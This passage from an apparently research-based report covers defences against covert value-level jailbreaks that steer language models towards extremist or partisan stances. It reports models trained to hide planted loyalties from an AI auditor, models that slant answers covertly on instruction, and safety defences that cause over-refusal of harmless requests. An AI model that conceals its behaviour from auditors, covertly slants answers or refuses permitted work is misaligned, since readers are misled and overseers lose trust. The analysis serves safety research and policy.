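indicates which way the model regards the sentence as leaning. Gurgurov and colleagues steered a model with similar directions. A probe only takes a reading, but it needs the same access to the running model, so it is an option for developers and for auditors of open models.

A probe can accurately detect a politically sensitive subject without revealing whether the model will give a slanted answer. *How Alignment Routes* (2026) reports that probes for political sensitivity were right 93.8 to 99.0 per cent of the time in four models, but the models' answers were very different. In Chinese-language tests, Qwen2.5-7B produced propaganda in 94 per cent of cases, while GLM-4-9B answered accurately in 88 per cent.

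The same study shows that accuracy can easily overstate what a probe has learned. Probes trained on randomly shuffled labels, which contain nothing to learn, could also reach 100 per cent accuracy. Their accuracy fell to chance only when the researchers tested them on a category of political question left out of the training data. A probe for extremist stances would need a similar check, such as training on some ideologies and testing on others.

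Reading activations has also helped less than expected when nobody knows what to look for. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models for *AuditBench* with planted behaviours, including secret geopolitical loyalties, and trained them not to confess. An AI investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, questioned each model and then made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. With chat alone, one of the guesses was right in 35.5 per cent of runs. The best tool raised this to 58.0 per cent and needed no access to activations. It used another model to write many varied openings, which the target continued as plain text.

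Tools that read or changed activations raised the average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent on models that had learned their behaviour from documents describing it and had received the milder training against confessing. They made almost no difference on models that had learned from example conversations. Sheshadri and colleagues also found that the investigator sometimes failed to make proper use of good evidence from a tool.

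An investigator may also fail because there is little to find. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) checked 13 of the smaller AuditBench models, including one meant to subtly favour Russian geopolitical interests in policy analysis. To pass, a model had to show its planted behaviour in more than half of its answers to relevant prompts, and its rate had to exceed that of the unmodified Qwen3-14B by clearly more than 20 percentage points. Seven of the 13 passed. The researchers could make this comparison because the unmodified model is public, but an outsider auditing a commercial chatbot usually has no unmodified copy.

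## What defences exist, and what do they cost?

Nobody appears to have tested a defence against a value-level jailbreak. The closest defences come from research on models that lean politically without being attacked, on users who openly demand a slant, and on prompts that hide an ordinary harmful request. Each might help against MICM, but each also has drawbacks for people who aren't attacking the model.

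### Training a model to treat both sides alike

*Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (Phan, Kim and colleagues, 2026) studies *covert political bias*, which is unequal treatment of matched political topics that shows only when someone compares the answers. In one example, GPT-5.5 received a request to criticise Islam and the same request about Christianity. It declined to make a blanket attack on Islam and criticised particular laws and movements instead, but for Christianity it listed ten kinds of harm.

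The test set contains 50 pairs of subjects, such as Karl Marx and Adam Smith, or gun control and Second Amendment rights. Each model was prompted to describe or argue how each subject is good, bad, right or wrong. Each prompt had five wordings, which gives 1,000 pairs of answers. A judge model produced two scores. Sentiment Consistency measures how evenly the two answers in a pair frame their subjects, using a list of 38 framing techniques, such as burying a point in mid-paragraph or hedging only the inconvenient facts. Helpfulness Consistency is the average helpfulness of the individual answers.

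A model can easily raise its framing or helpfulness score while lowering the other. A model that met every political question with caveats would frame both sides evenly but be of little use. Claude 3 Opus came close to this, with 48.6 per cent for framing and 24.4 per cent for helpfulness. A model that argued whatever it was asked to would be very helpful, but its answers would favour the same side as the prompt. Mistral Medium 3.5 leaned this way, with 31.1 per cent for framing and 82.9 per cent for helpfulness.

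Political Consistency Training therefore rewards both. It uses reinforcement learning, in which a model writes answers and training makes highly rewarded kinds of answer more likely. Half of the roughly 1,000 training prompts ask how good or bad some political position or figure is. The model loses 4 points for refusing and earns 2 for a direct, thoughtful answer.

The other half simply ask the model about a topic. The judge compares each answer with two samples, one with a hidden left-wing slant and one with a hidden right-wing slant, and gives the highest framing score to an answer midway between them. It then multiplies the framing score by a helpfulness score. A balanced and useful answer earns 12 points, a balanced but noncommittal one earns 4, and a useful but fully slanted one earns 3.

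| Model | Sentiment Consistency | Helpfulness Consistency |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-14B before training | 20.9% | 51.6% |
| Qwen3-14B after training | 61.5% | 95.1% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 47.4% | 87.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 38.0% | 76.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 39.3% | 64.3% |

These are large gains for a small model, though the judge must still have found some slant in at least 38 per cent of the pairs. Gemini 3.1 Pro was the judge during training and GPT-5.5 during testing. With three other judges, the trained model still had the highest average, but its framing score fell as low as 45.2 per cent. All the judges were language models, and the same list of techniques guided both the training and the test, so the model may partly have learned to satisfy the list.

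Anthropic's separate set of paired requests is a better check because its prompts look quite different. A model counts as even-handed if it helps both sides or declines both. Qwen3-14B's score rose from 82 to 98 per cent, while GPT-5.5 scored 90 per cent.

Instructions alone did much less. Anthropic adds an instruction about even-handedness to conversations on its own website, but not when companies use the model through its API. When Phan and colleagues added the instruction to Claude Opus 4.7, its framing score rose from 39.3 to 50.8 per cent, but its helpfulness fell from 64.3 to 52.4 per cent, so the average of the two hardly changed.

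### Could this training make steering easier?

The training targets bias that arises without an attacker, and the paper reports no test of covert attempts to steer the trained model. There are reasons to expect the training either to help or to do harm.

The training might help because half of it moves answers towards the middle when the user hasn't asked for a side. In a MICM prompt, the user doesn't openly ask for a side either, so the trained model might be harder to steer away from a balanced commentary. But the training prompts contained no hidden steering towards an ideology, so the model wasn't trained to resist it.

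The other half of the training makes a refusal the worst possible answer to a request for one side of an argument. On Anthropic's paired requests, the model's refusals fell from 4 per cent to zero. Refusals were the only visible protection MICM's targets had, so a model that has learned never to refuse political requests may be more willing to write what an attacker wants.

The helpfulness measure rewards some answers that a developer might want to exclude. One pair in the test set is the left-wing streamer Hasan Piker and the white nationalist Nick Fuentes, and a model would lose points for declining to explain how good or how right Fuentes is. Only 10 of the 2,000 answers are of this kind, so they barely affect the score.

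Researchers could settle the question by running MICM on a model before and after the training. The model would need to resist some attempts before the training. In MICM's experiment, the attack succeeded every time against Qwen3 8B, a smaller model from the same family as the one in this study, so training couldn't have raised the attack's success rate.

An operator may be able to slant a model's answers just by instructing it to, without an attack. To make slanted training samples, Phan and colleagues told four leading models to slant their answers to the left or the right and to hide the slant from the reader. Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.7 and Grok 4.3 produced clearly different left and right versions for at least 97 per cent of topics, and GPT-5.5 did so for 45 per cent. The slants themselves were ordinary partisan ones.

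### Correcting answers before anyone reads them

A company can also leave the model as it is and repair its answers. Panchagnula, Coburn and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-Time Mitigation of Adversarial Political Bias in Large Language Models*, tested this on summaries of US congressional proceedings. They asked five small open models to summarise transcripts of 100 short videos in about 100 words each. Some prompts were neutral, some used liberal or conservative language to invite a slant, and some ordered the model to ignore its safeguards and favour one side. A judge model rated each summary's political neutrality from 1 (extreme bias) to 5 (no bias).

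The researchers tried three remedies. The first gave the model standing instructions to list the arguments on both sides and drop the requested slant before writing. The second used preference learning on pairs of neutral and slanted summaries. The third, Recursive Self-Correction, had the model write a draft, criticise it for loaded language and partisan framing, and then rewrite it using the transcript. The table averages the scores of the five models.

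| Prompt | Defence | Mean neutrality |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Neutral | None | 4.24 |
| Slanted | None | 1.72 |
| Slanted | Standing instructions | 4.16 |
| Slanted | Preference learning | 3.98 |
| Order to ignore safeguards | None (first draft) | 2.47 |
| Order to ignore safeguards | Self-correction | 4.49 |
| Order to ignore safeguards | Self-correction and standing instructions | 4.56 |

The paper's main result is a rise from 2.14 to 4.56, but the two scores come from different prompts. The 2.14 is its figure for the slanted prompts, although the scores it lists for the five models average 1.72, and the 4.56 is for the prompts that ordered the model to ignore its safeguards. Comparing the drafts with their own corrections is fairer and shows a rise from 2.47 to 4.49, which is still a big improvement. The models' own safety training did little by comparison, engaging in only about 7 per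 cent of 1,200 prompts.

The gains were uneven. Preference learning left Qwen3.5-9B at 3.08, well below its 4.47 on neutral prompts. Self-correction also takes three rounds of writing instead of one, and the paper doesn't report the extra time or expense. One judge model did all the scoring, without human raters. It gave Phi-4-mini's corrected summaries about 4.5 and the same model's ordinary neutral summaries 3.64. Either the ordinary summaries were slanted or the judge gave higher scores to the cautious style of the corrected ones.

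Unlike BiasDef, which removes slanted documents before the model reads them, this kind of correction doesn't depend on where the slant came from. But it had two advantages here that it would lack against MICM. The prompts openly asked for a slant, so the models knew which instruction to discount. They also had a transcript to check the draft against. With the council's minutes, a model could notice that the first Mill Road summary left out 9,000 bus passengers. A commentary on a news event has no transcript to compare it with, so the model would have to recognise the ideology from the text alone.

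A separate model can do the rewriting instead. The one in *An Efficient and Modular Framework for Targeted Harm Mitigation in LLMS* (2026) receives an answer and a written definition of a risk, and returns a corrected answer, or nothing if it finds no harm. A company could write such a definition for extremist stances, but it would have to word it so that the rewriter left the speechwriter's partisan speech alone. The congressional study made no such exception, because it treated every slanted summary as a fault. An attacker who runs an open model on his own computer can skip the rewriting step.

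### Teaching models to infer implied harm

Chen and colleagues attacked recent models through prejudices that a text only implies. As a defence, they propose that developers teach models to work out what a request would lead to, infer the user's intention from that, and refuse if the intention is harmful. They did not build or test this defence, and the evidence for it comes from work on smaller models.

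The most direct evidence concerns filters. Ferrao, Müller-Hof and colleagues (2026), in *Paved with True Intents*, had people read 1,275 difficult prompts, write a sentence about what each user was trying to achieve, and label each prompt safe or harmful. They trained classifiers to state the user's intent before giving a verdict. Their best classifier, based on Llama 3.1 8B, earned a reward in training only if its verdict was right, and the reward also depended on how faithfully it described the intent.

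The trained model reached an average F1 score of 0.836 on five outside benchmarks, compared with 0.749 for the same model without training and 0.815 for GPT-5.4. When it was trained without the reward for describing the intent faithfully, it scored 0.818, so that reward added about 0.02, a small but probably real gain.

The error analysis is more encouraging than the averages. A simpler version of the classifier often missed harm because its description of the intent repeated the prompt's cover story. It also flagged harmless prompts because of a frightening word, sometimes after describing the user's harmless purpose correctly. The better training methods fixed many errors of both kinds, which suggests that inferring intent doesn't have to make a filter stricter with all prompts.

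But the people who labelled the prompts agreed only moderately about which were harmful, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.55. The classifiers also processed only prompts, and a value-level prompt may contain no sign of an attack.

In *Learning to Diagnose and Correct Moral Errors in Large Language Models*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained models of 1 to 4 billion parameters to find implied harm in a reply. They point out that a model may reject a call to shoot immigrants but accept a suggestion to buy them a boat home. Their models identify what a reply suggests people do, what would follow, and which moral values that would offend, and then revise the reply. They report that the method corrected social bias and toxic language better than the alternatives they tested.

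The boat example also shows the risk. Some people would make the remark out of contempt, but a person who supports paid voluntary return might suggest something similar and mean no insult. A model that has learned to find contempt in indirect remarks could attribute contempt to both speakers.

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Pragmatic Inference for Improving Social Reasoning Generalization in Large Language Models*, found that similar training helped small models apply moral reasoning to new situations. They avoided contested judgements by using only the 26 per cent of examples on which every annotator agreed. An attacker's mildly disguised extremist commentary would resemble the contested examples they left out.

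### What stricter defences would block

A history teacher might ask a model to explain why Nazi propaganda appealed to ordinary Germans, a novelist might ask for a fascist politician's speech, and an analyst who trains content moderators might ask for examples of coded antisemitism. These requests share subjects, and perhaps phrases, with an attack, so models may wrongly refuse them. There appears to be no published figure for how often this happens, so the rate has to be estimated from broader tests.

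Those tests suggest that safety and over-refusal usually rise together. *Refusing Intent, Not Form* (2026) reran several existing defences and found that every one that made a model safer also made it refuse more harmless requests. One of the paper's own methods avoided this by training the model on harmful and harmless requests in the same disguises, so that it has to learn from the intent. This method cut wrongful refusals on a standard test from 25.7 to 17.4 per cent. The test consists of harmless requests that look dangerous, as the teacher's and the analyst's do, so the rate for everyday questions would be much lower.

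*Deactivating Refusal Triggers* reports a related remedy, which is to extract the phrases that have come to trigger refusals and build harmless training examples around them. This reduced wrongful refusals with fewer examples than ordinary harmless data needed. A developer could do the same with history lessons and fiction about extremists. But for a value-level defence, the harmless examples would have to share the attack's whole way of describing events, and it isn't obvious how a model could then tell the two apart.

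A defence can also make answers worse without causing a refusal. *High-Risk Memories?* (2026) examined what early chatbots wrote about atrocities in Ukraine during the Second World War. ChatGPT added moralising statements to 40 to 50 per cent of its answers overall, but to every English answer about atrocities against Ukrainians. Google's Bard moralised in over 80 per cent of its English answers about particular atrocities against Poles, but only a quarter as often when asked the same questions in Russian. A class that used these chatbots would have received uneven moral guidance about comparable crimes. However, the systems are old, and the moralising may have had nothing to do with a defence.

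Refusals may hide a model's values without removing them. *Silenced Biases* (Himelstein, LeVi and colleagues, 2025) found that refusals concealed unfair preferences in ten models. A developer who relies on refusals may therefore wrongly conclude that a model has no objectionable leanings.

### Who decides which values are acceptable?

Each of these defences requires someone to decide which stances are acceptable. Political Consistency Training uses the midpoint between a left-wing and a right-wing sample, both written by Gemini, on topics drawn from American and other Western politics. Phan and colleagues acknowledge that the midpoint of an issue isn't necessarily where most people agree. They suggest that developers could aim for the views of a real or simulated citizens' assembly, a randomly chosen group that deliberates and recommends policy.

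The choice can affect a model's policy preferences as well as its framing. Training moved Qwen3-14B's own preferences from −8.1 to −5.0 on a scale built from simulated preferences of American politicians, where Joe Biden scores −9.4 and Mitt Romney +9.5. The paper's list of 38 techniques also counts false balance as a form of bias, because it gives a fringe view more credit than it deserves. A judge can apply that rule only if it can already identify which views are fringe.

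People who favour strict limits argue that a chatbot can spread a bigoted outlook much further than a newspaper columnist can, to millions of people who take the chatbot for a neutral authority. Phan and colleagues cite an experiment with 935 voters in which brief conversations with models reduced stated support for Donald Trump among roughly a fifth of his supporters. If a model's ordinary leanings can do that, they argue, a company shouldn't wait for proof of harm before it excludes stances that deny some people's equal worth. They add that refusing to write propaganda doesn't silence anyone, since whoever asked for it can still write it themselves.

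Those who put viewpoint freedom first object to giving that power to a few companies. They see a model as a tool for expressing the user's opinions, and think the user should answer for them. In their view, a strong opinion isn't a bias or a deception, and a citizen who wants help arguing for lower immigration has as good a claim to it as one arguing for higher immigration. They also point out that limits rarely affect all sides equally. If a model argues one side's case fluently but lectures the other side about complexity, the safeguard is itself a political influence. They think it is wrong to deceive an audience, so they want rules that target deception and leave opinions alone.

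The two camps disagree mainly about mistakes near the boundary of hate speech, and less about neo-Nazism itself. Even Sorensen and colleagues, who want models to serve many outlooks, accept that developers may exclude hate speech. But a defence against value-level jailbreaks has to judge what a text implies, and it would most often misjudge lawful opponents of immigration. People who think missing propaganda is the worse error will accept those misjudgements, while people who regard them as censorship won't. Better measurements would show how many people each policy affects, but not which error is worse.

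### The rules as they stand

Existing rules mostly concern openly harmful content, deceiving audiences or government purchases. The table shows how far they apply to someone who steers a model's values.

| Rule | A user who steers a model | An operator who steers its own product |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Developers' bans on hateful and extremist content | Yes | Yes, but a developer that runs its own product polices itself |
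| Developers' rules on political even-handedness | Hardly, since users may ask for a side | In part, since it may choose a viewpoint but not pass it off as neutral |
| EU ban on manipulative techniques | Rarely | Yes, if significant harm is likely |
| US federal rules on ideological neutrality | No | Only if it supplies a federal agency |

OpenAI's rules forbid its models to contribute to extremist agendas that promote violence, and Anthropic's usage policy bans the promotion of violent extremism and hatred. These rules cover the attacker in MICM, and the developer can close his account, but covert phrasing makes him hard to notice. An operator that builds on another company's model can also lose its account. xAI both makes and runs Grok, so when Grok expressed stances that xAI said it didn't allow, xAI was enforcing its policy against itself.

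The rules on even-handedness protect the reader more than they restrict the user. OpenAI's default of objectivity does not apply when a user openly asks for one side of an argument. Anthropic's instruction on even-handedness covers only its own website, so an operator that uses the model elsewhere has to write its own.

Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act has, since February 2025, banned certain AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. The ban applies when the technique aims to materially distort people's behaviour, or has that effect, by impairing their ability to make an informed decision. The technique must also lead them to a decision they wouldn't otherwise have made, in a way that causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. Fines can reach €35 million or 7 per cent of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

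An operator that secretly slanted its chatbot could meet this definition, but only if the consequences were serious. An answer about a bus lane that was slanted towards taxpayers' concerns would fall far short. Even a steady extremist slant might be hard to prosecute, because someone would have to connect it with particular decisions and a likely harm. The ban is an even poorer fit for a user who steers a model, because he is manipulating the system himself, and the people he later misleads read his published text instead of using the system. The Act also exempts individuals from the duties of a deployer when their use is purely personal. An organisation that ran a model to produce deceptive propaganda would be closer to falling under the ban.

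In the United States, the executive order *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (July 2025) requires federal agencies to buy only language models that are truth-seeking and ideologically neutral. Developers may not intentionally build partisan or ideological judgements into a model's answers unless the user asks for those judgements or can readily see them. A supplier can meet the transparency requirement by disclosing material such as its system prompt. A supplier that breaks its contract may have to pay for the model's removal.

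The order applies to a supplier that hides a slant in a product for a federal agency, but not to the same company's public chatbot. It explicitly allows judgements that a user prompts, so an official who steered the agency's model would not breach it. The order also names diversity, equity and inclusion as an example of a dogma that models must not favour, and many supporters of those policies would not accept that as a neutral starting point.
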